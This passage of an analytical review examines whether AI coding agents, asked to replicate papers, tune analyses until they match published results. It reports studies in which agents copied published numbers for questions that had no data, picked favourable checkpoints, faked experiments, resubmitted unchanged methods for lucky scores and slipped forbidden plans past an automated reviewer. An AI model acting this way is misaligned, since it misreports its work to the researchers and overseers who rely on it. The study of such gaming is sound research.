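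Suppose the agent looks at the judge's scores before it sets a cut-off, as careful analysts often do. It sees 40 answers at 7 or above and 22 at 6. The answers at 6 seem to belong with the concealing answers, so the agent sets the cut-off at 6 and calculates one rate, 31%. Now suppose chance had produced a different sample, with 58 answers at 7 or above and 21 at 6. A cut-off of 7 now looks natural, and the agent reports 29%. Each analysis is defensible on its own, but both rates came out near the published 30% because the agent chose the cut-off after seeing the scores. A fixed cut-off of 7 would have given 20% and 29% for the two samples, and a fixed cut-off of 6 would have given 31% and 39.5%.

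If an auditor asks how many analyses this agent ran, the true answer is one, but the number it would have been willing to run biases the result.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) studied agents doing data analysis outside AI safety. It gave them all the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some agents' instructions stated a belief that favoured immigration, and others' stated the opposite belief. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, the two groups' average results were almost identical. The gap then widened from round to round, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report.

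Examining the final reports would not have exposed this. Across four research questions, a second AI system checked 160 reported analyses for serious errors and passed 86% of them. The 100 analyses behind each report were visible only because the researchers had logged them.

### Multiverse analysis

If many analyses are defensible, a researcher can run all of them and report the whole range of results. This is called multiverse analysis, and a specification curve is one way to plot it. The 2,430 anchoring configurations form a multiverse, and Zhang's 12 judge prompts form a smaller one. However, somebody has to list the defensible choices, and the list may reflect that person's habits.

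Miao and colleagues use agents to produce the list, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes several personas with opposing beliefs and one with none. Each persona guides 20 agents, which log every analysis they try. Another agent then discards analyses with serious errors. For the immigration question, this process cost about $100 and produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained after the errors were removed. The middle 95% of the remaining estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created considerably more uncertainty than the choice of survey respondents.

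The method also measures how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues define the m-value as twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. An m-value of 0.05 means the result is among the most extreme 5%. Of the analyses that human teams had reported on the same question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05.

The m-value flags extreme results, so it can miss a replication that an agent has tuned to match a target that isn't extreme. Suppose that defensible configurations of the hint experiment give concealment rates that follow a bell curve, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 6 points. A tuned result of 31% would have an m-value of about 0.07, and one of 27% about 0.24. Both are above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so neither would be flagged. The full distribution would be much more useful, because it would show that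 most configurations give rates well below the published 30%.

The distribution depends on who decides which analyses are defensible. Miao and colleagues asked three human experts to judge each of 40 analyses and found only modest agreement about which had serious errors. The distribution also depends on the agents, but rebuilding it with a different agent and model gave very similar rankings of the human results.

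### The chance of at least one match

If p is the chance that one try falls within the tolerance, the chance that it misses is 1 − p. The chance that k independent tries all miss is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one match is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the first case, an agent changes only the seed. The true rate is again 20%, and a match is any result from 27% to 33%. With 200 answers, the standard error is 2.8 points, so 27% is about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The exact binomial chance of a match is 1.0% for one try, and the chance of at least one match is 19% after 20 tries and 64% after 100. A bell curve gives 0.7%, 13% and 49%, which are too low because the number of concealing answers is small and whole.

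Even these figures are too high if the questions stay the same, because they are calculated as if all 200 answers were equally uncertain. Suppose instead that the model always conceals on 15 questions, never on 135, and half the time on the other 50. The average rate is still 20%, but only 50 answers can change with the seed, and the chance of a match in one try drops to about 1 in 22,000. Larsen's models behaved somewhat like this, with most requests getting the same label every time.

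The agent could also change the judge, the threshold and the prompts. If the results of all defensible configurations, including sampling error, had a standard deviation of 6 points, the lower edge of the tolerance would be only 1.2 standard deviations away, and p would rise to about 10.7%. Seven tries would then give the agent a better than even chance of a match, and 20 tries would give it an 89% chance. A standard deviation of 6 points is plausible because Zhang's 12 judge wordings alone produced about that much for two of the six models she tested, although they produced nearly 9 points for DeepSeek V3 and less than 1 for GPT-4.1.

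Larger samples prevent an agent from matching the published result by searching over seeds. With 800 answers, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and luck with the seed almost never adds 7 points. Larger samples don't correct for a lenient judge, which will be just as lenient on 800 answers as on 200. If the benchmark tightens its tolerance to 1.5 points either way, an agent that searches 20 configurations still has a 65% chance of a match, while an honest agent that runs the experiment once fails about 64% of the time, even when the true rate is exactly 30%.

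### What a match is worth after a search

A match supports the paper only to the extent that it is more likely when the paper is right than when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this. Here it is the chance of a match if the true rate is 30%, divided by the chance if the true rate is 20%. A ratio of 1 means the match doesn't help show which rate is true.

| What the agent did | Chance of a match if the true rate is 30% | Chance of a match if the true rate is 20% | Likelihood ratio |
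|---|---|---|---|
| Ran one seed | 64.5% | 0.67% | about 96 |
| Searched 20 seeds | nearly 100% | 12.5% | 8 |
| Ran one configuration | 38.3% | 10.7% | 3.6 |
| Searched 20 configurations | nearly 100% | 89% | 1.1 |

The first two rows use the bell curve. With exact binomial chances, the ratios are about 67 and 5.

A reader who initially thinks the two rates equally likely should be about 99% sure of the published rate after a match from a single seed, 89% sure after a match found by searching 20 seeds, and 53% sure after one found by searching 20 configurations. A reader who doesn't know about the search will overestimate the evidence. For example, the report might describe only a single run with 200 answers, which suggests a ratio of 96, when the true ratio after a search of 20 configurations is 1.1.

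The third row shows that a match can be weak evidence even without a search. If nobody knows which judge or wording the original researchers used, an honest agent has to pick one, and that makes the result less certain.

Information is lost when the agent leaves out the misses, not when it runs the search. Twenty seeds with 200 answers each make 4,000 answers, and their average has a standard error of only 0.6 points if the answers are independent. That is precise enough to distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 30% with near certainty. The agent has collected strong evidence against the published rate but reported only the one run that seems to support it. A miss in all 20 configurations would also be informative, because the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000 if the true rate is 30%.

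### When the tries are not independent

These figures for repeated tries assume that the tries are independent, which is reasonable for new seeds but often wrong for other settings. When an agent applies a new judge or threshold to the same 200 answers, the sampling error in those answers carries over. Two similar wordings of a prompt are likely to give similar rates. Correlated tries cover less of the range of possible results, so 20 of them may be no more likely to produce a match than a few independent ones.

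If all 20 tries always gave the same result, the chance of a match would stay at 10.7%, as with a single try, and the likelihood ratio would stay at 3.6. If the correlation between any two tries is 0.5, the chance of at least one match in 20 is about 57%, compared with 89% for independent tries, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.7 instead of 1.1. The match is then slightly stronger evidence than under independence, but still weak.

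The calculation also assumes that the agent chooses its next configuration blindly. An agent that has measured 20% and wants 30% knows that lowering the cut-off can only raise the rate, and it can often guess which judge is more lenient. It will therefore usually need fewer tries than the formula gives. In the threshold example with 200 scored answers, it needs only one change, lowering the cut-off from 7 to 6.

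## What agents do when asked to reproduce published results

An agent that could match the published number by moving one threshold may leave it alone. Only experiments can show how often agents move it, and none of the large studies of replicating agents has measured this for safety experiments. The studies covered social science, economics and general machine learning, and most scored the agents' final answers without counting their attempts. They still found agents copying numbers that no run could have produced and, in one case, choosing the version of a neural network that behaved as the paper described. They also found agents contradicting published papers thousands of times.

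### Questions with no data behind them

In June 2026, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 questions about 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. For each paper, the agent receives the original code and data, but not the title, the authors' names or any results files. It has to run the code and answer questions such as the value of a specific coefficient in a table. It cannot search the web.

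The researchers first ran every paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that exactly matched the published ones each time. A faithful run therefore gives the published answer for 211 of the questions.

The other ten questions have no correct number, because the necessary data or code are missing. For example, one paper on survey cheating used German and American samples, but only the German data are available. One question is what proportion of the American respondents cheated at least once, and the agent's instructions are to answer "No Data" if it cannot work this out.

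The researchers tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex). Each agent went through the benchmark three times with the code and data alone, and three times with the published paper as well. In a third condition, the agents had the paper and a message in which the "principal investigator" asked them to try other defensible analyses and select the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper".

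| What the agent had | Claude Code, ten questions without data | Codex, ten questions without data | Claude Code, all 221 | Codex, all 221 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Code, data and paper | 63.3% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 65.4% |
| Code, data, paper and message | 70.0% | 60.0% | 94.1% | 74.1% |

Without access to the paper, both agents always recognised that the ten questions had no answer, but with access they sometimes reported the paper's number as their own result. Claude Code did this even though its standard instructions were to answer "strictly based on replicated outputs".

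The researchers used different baselines for the two agents when they assessed the message's effect. They compared Codex's 60% with the 90% it scored with the paper, but Claude Code's 70% with the 100% it scored without the paper. Since the third condition included the paper, Claude Code's 70% should be compared with the 63.3% it scored with the paper. On that basis, the message didn't lower Claude Code's score any further than seeing the paper already had, while Codex's score fell by 30 percentage points.

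The test also had only ten questions. Each agent answered them three times in each condition, giving 30 answers, so Claude Code's scores of 63.3% and 70% are 19 and 21 correct answers. Codex went from 27 to 18, and three questions that it got wrong in every run could account for the whole drop. Claude Code's fall from 30 correct answers to 19 when it received the paper is the clearest result, but it also comes from the same ten questions.

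These errors are echoing, and the benchmark could hardly have detected result-matching. On the ten questions, the agent has no data to analyse, so it has no configurations to choose among. On the other 211, the code already gives the published answer, so an agent that runs it correctly has nothing to tune. An agent would be tempted to tune when the code runs but gives a different number from the paper's, and the researchers left out such results to keep the scoring clean. An agent might still make a mistake, for instance while translating the code into another programming language, and then adjust the analysis until it produced the published number. The benchmark would count that as a correct reproduction.

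The scoring would also count a correct answer copied from the paper, which matters for interpreting the improvement in Codex's overall score. Leaving out the ten questions, Codex answered about 60% correctly with the code and data alone, 64% with the paper and 75% with the message. The share of questions on which its code failed to produce an answer fell from 17.8% to 12.2% and then to 0.5%. The researchers think the message made Codex persist through errors, which is plausible. But the paper also contains the answers to these questions, and both agents copied from it when they had no data. If Codex sometimes did the same when its code crashed, its score would have risen in the same way.

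The message also differs from ordinary instructions because it is an explicit request for the analysis closest to the paper. An agent that complied and said so would be doing open calibration. The experiment therefore tests how far agents comply with such a request. It does not show what they do without one.

### Knowing which paper it is

The researchers found a related effect on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. Claude Code and Codex answered every question correctly on the original benchmark, which shows agents each paper's title, authors and other identifying details. When the researchers removed those details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

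They suspect that the agents were retrieving or inferring some answers from the papers' identities. Alternatively, removing names from the files may have broken some of the code. Codex had no failed runs before the names were removed and failed on 16.7% of questions afterward, which accounts for most of its decline. These failures fit both explanations, because an agent that can retrieve or infer the answer does not need working code.

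Memory seems to have played a small part on SocSci-Repro-Bench, where the details were always hidden. The researchers asked the agents to guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year from its code and data. Claude Code got all four right for 11.1% of papers, and Codex for none. Claude Code also did slightly better on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%).

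An agent that replicates a safety paper normally works under the less favourable conditions, because its user gives it the paper, with the title on the first page and the target result in the abstract. If the original model or judge is no longer available, the agent is in much the same position as with the American survey data. It cannot run the experiment the paper describes, but it can see a number that would satisfy the user.

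### Training an agent on a judge's score

Falck and colleagues tried to train an agent to replicate papers more faithfully. Their task set, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and a small share of a GPU to recreate it. Many of the original experiments are far too large to run within those limits, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

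For each task, one language model writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. Another model then acts as judge. It has the original figure, the agent's code, the history of changes to that code and a full record of what the agent did, and it can rerun the code itself. In about ten minutes it scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on each of five points:

1. how closely the new figure resembles the original
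2. how well the replication supports the paper's claim
3. whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
4. how well the agent used its computing budget
5. whether the agent acted with scientific integrity

The average of the five is the agent's score.

A judge with access to the whole run can see abandoned attempts that a program checking only the final number would miss. But two of the five points are for agreement with the paper. An agent that honestly showed a published claim to be false could therefore lose up to 40% of the marks, while an agent with full marks on everything except integrity would lose 20%. However, a judge that noticed cheating would probably lower the agent's other scores too, and false claims may be rare in Replica because Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers.

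They used this score to train Faraday, a fairly small language model that directs Codex to write the code. Faraday attempted each training task eight times, and reinforcement learning made the behaviour in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Faraday had no access to the rubric. It outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 test tasks, which came from fields of science absent from its training. None of the examples that Falck and colleagues describe is a safety experiment.

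### A favourable checkpoint

To find out why Faraday scored higher, Falck and colleagues read the runs in which it beat the other two agents by the widest margins. One of these runs comes closer to result-matching than anything in SocSci-Repro-Bench.

The figure came from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, an older type of neural network for sequences, and shows networks that have learned to produce a signal that switches on and off at regular intervals. Faraday and Codex each tried to train such a network, and both failed at first. Faraday's coding tool proposed setting the network's internal values by hand, so that it would produce the signal without having learned anything. Faraday stopped this and found a way of training that worked. Codex, working alone, chose starting values and added training objectives that pushed the network towards the desired signal. It then searched the checkpoints, the copies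 of the network saved during training, and picked one that showed the expected result.

Each checkpoint is a configuration, and Codex chose among them by how well they matched the paper's description. If its write-up left out the less favourable checkpoints, this met all three conditions for result-matching. A reader who saw only the selected network would conclude that LSTMs trained this way learn the task, but in the run this network learned it only with a lot of steering and only at certain points in training.

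Codex did all this without seeing the original figure. The paper's text and the caption gave it enough of a target by describing what the network should do. Blacking out a figure or a number therefore gives limited protection when the surrounding text states the finding.

In some other runs, the agent bypassed the experiment altogether. One figure in the Voyager paper tests whether skills an agent learned while exploring help it with new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills, including the ones that solved the new tasks, so there was nothing left to learn or transfer. In a materials simulation experiment, Codex labelled its results as a shift from low to high temperature, although the program that generated both datasets had no temperature setting. Both figures could look right to someone who did not read the code.

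Falck and colleagues looked for the cases most favourable to Faraday, so these examples do not show how often Claude or Codex take such shortcuts. A similar search through Faraday's worst runs might have found shortcuts there too.

### Does judging the whole run reduce gaming?

Falck and colleagues suggest that their way of scoring may give agents less reason to cheat. A fixed test has to be specified in advance, so an agent in training can learn exactly how to satisfy it. The agent would find it harder to predict what a judge will look for when examining the whole run afterwards. The researchers report that Faraday completed tasks as intended more often than the other agents did, but say it remains to be seen whether the approach will hold up more widely.

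The argument depends on the judge recognising good work, so Falck and colleagues compared its rankings with those of human experts. Twenty participants, who all had or were working towards a doctorate, ranked several attempts at the same task from best to worst. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.19 between the judge and the human experts, 0.30 between two human experts, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge.

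If there are no ties, a tau of 0.19 means that the judge and a human ordered about 60% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Two humans agreed on about 65%, so the task is hard for humans too. Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which their judge disagreed with a simpler one, so agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher. In a second study, they selected 41 cases in which the judge strongly preferred Faraday. Humans ranked Faraday above both other agents in 29 of them, compared with about 14 expected from random ranking.

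The judge's scores agree with each other much more than they agree with people's scores. Falck and colleagues consider this consistency an advantage, because noisy scores make training unstable. But it also means that training will repeatedly reward anything the judge scores more highly than human experts would, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such differences. Changing the scoring target helps little if the changes always favor the same things.

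The judge's separate scores for the five points give more direct evidence. Faraday beat the other agents on the resemblance of its figures, its support for the paper's claims and the depth of its experiments. It only matched Claude, which had no training on Replica, on scientific integrity. Going by these scores, the training mostly improved Faraday's ability to produce convincing replications. It may also have made Faraday more honest than before, but a fair test of whole-run judging would compare Faraday with an otherwise identical agent rewarded only for the final figure, and count the shortcuts each one took.

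### A challenge that paid equally for disagreement

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, ran a public challenge that invited people to have their coding agents reproduce the papers accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The challenge did not reward agreement with the published results. It covered every subject at the conference, and most of the papers had nothing to do with safety.

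For each paper, the participant's agent published a logbook with a page for every major claim, and an automated judge gave each claim a verdict. Under Hugging Face's (2026) rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a toy-scale reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) also lists a prize of $500 in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result, and states that people would check the winning logbooks.

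An agent in this challenge gained nothing by turning a mismatch into a match if the mismatch was clear enough to count as a falsification. It did gain by turning an uncertain result into a definite match or falsification. Some participants tracked their points closely. For example, the logbook JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, covers a paper that proposes a method for running language models on long texts. The logbook contains Claude Haiku 4.5's results on ten general mathematics problems and an estimate that they will earn two toy-scale points.

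Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asked them to launch their experiments through a tool that saved each command and its output. Agents could still test their code in separate local runs first, and a complete record of the agent's session was required only for two special prizes. Agents could also see the published result throughout. The instructions' sample entry for a successful claim reads "measured 0.841 F1 vs 0.843 reported (within noise)".

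Participants could replace an expensive commercial model with an open one of a similar class and still have the result count as a full reproduction, if they documented the change and the paper was not about the replaced model. This substitution is a sensible way to save money in general machine learning, but in many safety experiments it would change the object of study.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid), the organisers' own account, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks examining 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Many other claims were undecided because code or data were missing, or because the agent had tested them only on a small scale.

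Some of the falsifications exposed real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and code that optimised a different quantity from the one in its paper's equations. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections. But reviewers later disproved other falsifications, so agents that are free to disagree with a paper can also reject its claims wrongly.

One logbook examines a claim fairly close to AI safety. The original paper reports that rewarding a model for its reasoning steps as well as its final answers makes it exploit fewer shortcuts and reason better. *Reproduction logbook* accepts five of the paper's claims but rejects this one, based on the paper's own released table. On the hardest problems, the shortcut rate fell from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the version of the reward, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 tries also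 fell, from 42.8% to 3.1% or 0.7%. An agent biased toward agreeing with the paper could have reported only the drop in the shortcut rate.

### Opposite verdicts on the same claim

Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about 11% of those examined. A Hugging Face user checked the public records for these conflicts and posted the results in a reply to ProCreations, the second-place participant. The user found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. ProCreations had 267 successful falsifications, and for 142 of them another participant's agent had earned a "verified" on the same claim. The same language model, GLM-5.2, made all of these judgments.

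One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 at 60 different network widths and found that the statement failed there. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths and found that it held. That agent also tested 0.66, where the result did not match the claim, and attributed the mismatch to slow convergence of the calculation. The judge accepted both logbooks.

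The second agent disclosed the one result that disagreed with the paper, so this was not result-matching. But it found an innocent explanation for that result and did not test that explanation, which is close to the stopping bias that physicists describe. The rules gave the agent no incentive to favour the paper, because a falsification would have earned as many points.

The user who found the conflict did not blame the judge, which had graded each logbook on the evidence inside it. A verdict therefore applies to the logbook and only indirectly to the paper. If an agent never runs the test that would refute a claim, or runs it and leaves it out, a judge that reads only the logbook cannot take that test into account. The conflicts were noticed because there were about three logbooks for every paper. Someone who commissions a single replication of a safety paper would see one verdict, with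 no sign that another agent might have reached the opposite one.

### Agents that look for discrepancies

Several large audits found that agents were good auditors of published papers, which suggests that they don't strongly prefer to agree with them. None of these audits dealt specifically with safety research.

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, used agents to check all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026. The agents confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. The Chinese press gives two totals to compare these numbers with. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) counts 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. On either count, the agents confirmed more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one paper in ten.

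Many of these failures came from missing files, broken software or models that had been withdrawn, so the agent had no result to compare with the paper's. In other cases, the paper contradicted its own release. One paper advertised a method that trains 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of its parameters trained. Another included a table on the reliability of a judge model, but the table appeared nowhere in the released code.

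A much smaller study, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, had the opposite outcome. Its coding agent broke each paper into targets and could not finish until its workspace held evidence for them. In twelve runs on four papers, it matched all 158 targets it had recorded. Sound papers and careful work could explain this, but so could the choice of targets. Repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets, so the agent partly chose what it was measured against, and an agent that prefers easy targets can match all of them without tuning anything.

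In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tested whether the discrepancies that agents report are real. Their system compared NeurIPS papers with the code behind them, and a second pass tried to refute each finding before the system reported it. It reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these and judged two to be wrong and another ten to be correct but trivial. The check covered only reported discrepancies, so it doesn't show how many the agents missed or explained away.

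The largest audit comes from economics. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the published code and data of 4,452 articles from five leading journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%), counting those in the appendices. A flag doesn't mean that an article's conclusion is wrong, but a model that quietly adjusted every calculation to match the article would have flagged hardly any articles.

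The instructions probably explain much of the difference between these audits and SocSci-Repro-Bench. Schwartz and colleagues built their workflow to look for discrepancies, so finding one counted as a success. SocSci-Repro-Bench used a message requesting the results closest to the paper, and Codex supplied numbers for data it did not have. An instruction simply to "replicate this paper" falls between these two, and an agent may well take it as a request for matching results. Giving the same agents the same papers under both kinds of instruction would show how much the wording matters, but none of these studies did so.

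Schwartz and colleagues also used their workflow to search the data behind 1,908 economics articles for a single unit, such as one person or one region, whose removal would greatly change an estimate. In 963 of the articles, about half, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An agent could therefore sometimes move its estimate towards the published one by excluding a single unit, and could defend the exclusion as the removal of an outlier.

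## What agents do in data analysis and alignment research

Researchers have varied agents' instructions more systematically in ordinary data analysis, where an agent tests a hypothesis with no published number to match. Others have observed agents trying to raise a score over many attempts, in one case on AI safety benchmarks. Most of this work is not about replication, but it shows when agents do and don't select among results.

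### One hypothesis and three prompts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already tested this hypothesis on the same survey data and reached conflicting results. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did the task 20 times under each of three prompts. In every run, the agent wrote a plan before analysing any data, then saved its estimates in a table and chose a verdict: support, lack of support or not testable.

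The neutral prompt included the rule "Do not tune results" and a mention that an earlier study had found no general effect, so even agents given this prompt had seen one published answer. The biased prompt gave the agent the role of a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The confirmatory prompt contained an instruction to try other defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

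The stated belief had little effect. Both agents' average estimates stayed almost the same. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, opposing beliefs made the agents' results diverge once the agents could build on earlier rounds, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to plan before they saw any results. A belief probably has more influence when an agent can act on it repeatedly, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

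The confirmatory prompt had a much larger effect on one agent. In the table, an estimate favours the hypothesis if it is negative and statistically significant.

| Agent and prompt | Runs that ended in "support" | Estimates that favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex, confirmatory | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

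### Estimates and verdicts

Claude Code's estimates changed so little that the difference could be due to chance, but its verdicts reversed. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore treat estimates and verdicts as separate places where bias can enter. Someone who compared only the saved estimates would conclude that the prompt had almost no effect, while someone who read only the conclusions would think the evidence had reversed.

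The same can happen in a replication. Suppose an agent runs the invented hint experiment under several configurations and gets concealment rates between 20% and 26%, compared with the published 30%. It could report every rate accurately and still conclude that the finding "broadly replicates". A program that checks the rates against a tolerance would reject the replication, but a user who reads only the conclusion would not notice the gap.

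Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts to missing decision rules. In 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt, Claude Code specified what would count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of six policy outcomes. Under the confirmatory prompt, it did so in only eight. Of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, at least ten ended in a verdict of support, compared with two of the nine neutral runs without one.

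But missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. Eighteen confirmatory runs ended in support, and at most 12 of those lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Part of the reason may be that the rules became easier to satisfy, since the number of plans that required several outcomes to agree fell from six to two. Claude Code also applied its rules less often. Ten of its conclusions quoted the planned rule under the neutral prompt, but only two did under the confirmatory prompt. In one run, it skipped the test its plan called for and used a looser count of results instead.

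A decision rule is weak protection if the agent writes it after learning which answer the user wants, or if nobody checks that the conclusion follows the rule.

### Fewer contrary results from Codex

Codex's verdicts hardly changed, and Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the confirmatory prompt did not affect its choice of analyses at all. They point out that Codex's share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0% when it was prompted for negative ones.

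This fall does not support their reading. The hypothesis predicts negative effects, so significant positive estimates are evidence against it, and an agent selecting results that favour the hypothesis would report fewer of them. The share of significant negative estimates hardly rose, so the significant positive estimates were mostly replaced by non-significant ones.

The study does not establish why this happened. Under the confirmatory prompt, Codex, among other changes, controlled for countries' multiculturalism policies much less often and adjusted more often for fixed differences between countries and between years. Such changes could have removed contrary results, whether or not Codex made them for that purpose. Chance could also explain the fall, because the confidence intervals for the two prompts overlap. The fall is therefore only weak evidence of selection.

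### Showing agents the published table

In a separate test, closer to a replication, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the same two agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the earlier study that had found no effect. In some runs, the agents had a description of the statistical model but not the original code. In others, they also had the table of published results.

Seeing the table did not help the agents match the size of the effects. Claude Code matched 17.2% of the coefficients exactly without the table and 14.7% with it, while Codex matched 58.1% without it and 56.9% with it. Each published coefficient also had a significance marker and a z-score, which measures how far the estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. The table did help Codex match the coefficient, z-score and marker together, which it did for 1.1% of coefficients when it had only the methods and for an average of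 39.4% when it had the table.

Two Codex runs produced most of that improvement. Each got at least 95.8% of the values right, while some other runs got almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs worked out the original software's calculation and rounding rules. If they did this by trying several calculations and keeping the one that matched the printed z-scores, they calibrated their method to the published values, so the match does not test those values.

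The original table also gave one coefficient two stars for significance, although its z-score qualified for only one under the table's legend. None of the reproductions matched the printed stars, even when the agents had the whole paper, which is some evidence that they were not simply copying. However, agents with the original code could get the correct answer by running it, so they had little reason to copy.

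### Requests that agents refuse

The confirmatory prompt made selection sound respectable by describing it as a choice among defensible approaches. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) found that such wording affects whether agents comply. They ran 640 analysis sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce a significant result, but both searched for one when the researchers presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty.

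The refusals show that the agents could recognise p-hacking when a user openly asked for it. They are less reassuring about replication, because a request to match the published result seldom sounds like misconduct.

### Searching for a better safety score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied Claude Opus 4.8 agents that looked for training methods to make a small language model less prone to one of ten failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. All five could see a leaderboard of the results so far.

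The score combined three to five public safety benchmarks. For each one, a separate program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed. It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the values together, so a method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark unimproved. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method before training and could not revise the description after seeing the score.

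The agents' job was to find the method with the best score, so selecting by score was not a fault in itself. But the best score in a large group is usually partly luck, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true quality.

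The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about, so the improvements were not just luck or overfitting to the visible benchmarks. However, when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the resulting method did not generalise.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The score the agent could see came from an automated audit, in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour. The best of more than 50 solutions scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A similar audit had served as an independent test in the main experiments, but here the agent was optimising the audit score, so part of the 65% may reflect selection among the solutions.

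### Resubmitting a method in the hope of a better score

Chen and colleagues used a language model to search the record of every attempt for cheating, including the agent's chain of thought, and then to review the suspicious cases in full. This confirmed rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data to imitate a benchmark. Some agents also tried to get forbidden plans past the automated reviewer.

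The resubmissions are the clearest example in this research of an agent searching over seeds in a safety experiment. The agent deliberately resubmitted a method that was no better than before to get a higher score by chance. The same search would tune a replication to match the published result if the agent stopped when the score was close to the published one instead of when it was high.

At a rate of 2.4% per attempt, a project with 150 attempts would contain three or four such cases. The true number of lucky draws is probably higher, because an agent that changes an unimportant training setting before resubmitting also gets another draw, and a reviewer may count that as a new method. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

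### Faked improvements on machine learning tasks

Agents trying to raise a score can also fake the work. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave two models from 2025 the papers, code and data for 48 general machine learning tasks and asked them to beat the published results. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give an agent tools and manage its work. The standard scaffold let the model proceed step by step, while the search scaffold explored several solutions and kept the promising ones. The table shows the share of runs that the integrity checks flagged as specification gaming.

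| Model | Standard scaffold, 6-hour runs | Standard scaffold, 12-hour runs | Search scaffold, both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 47.9% | 0% |
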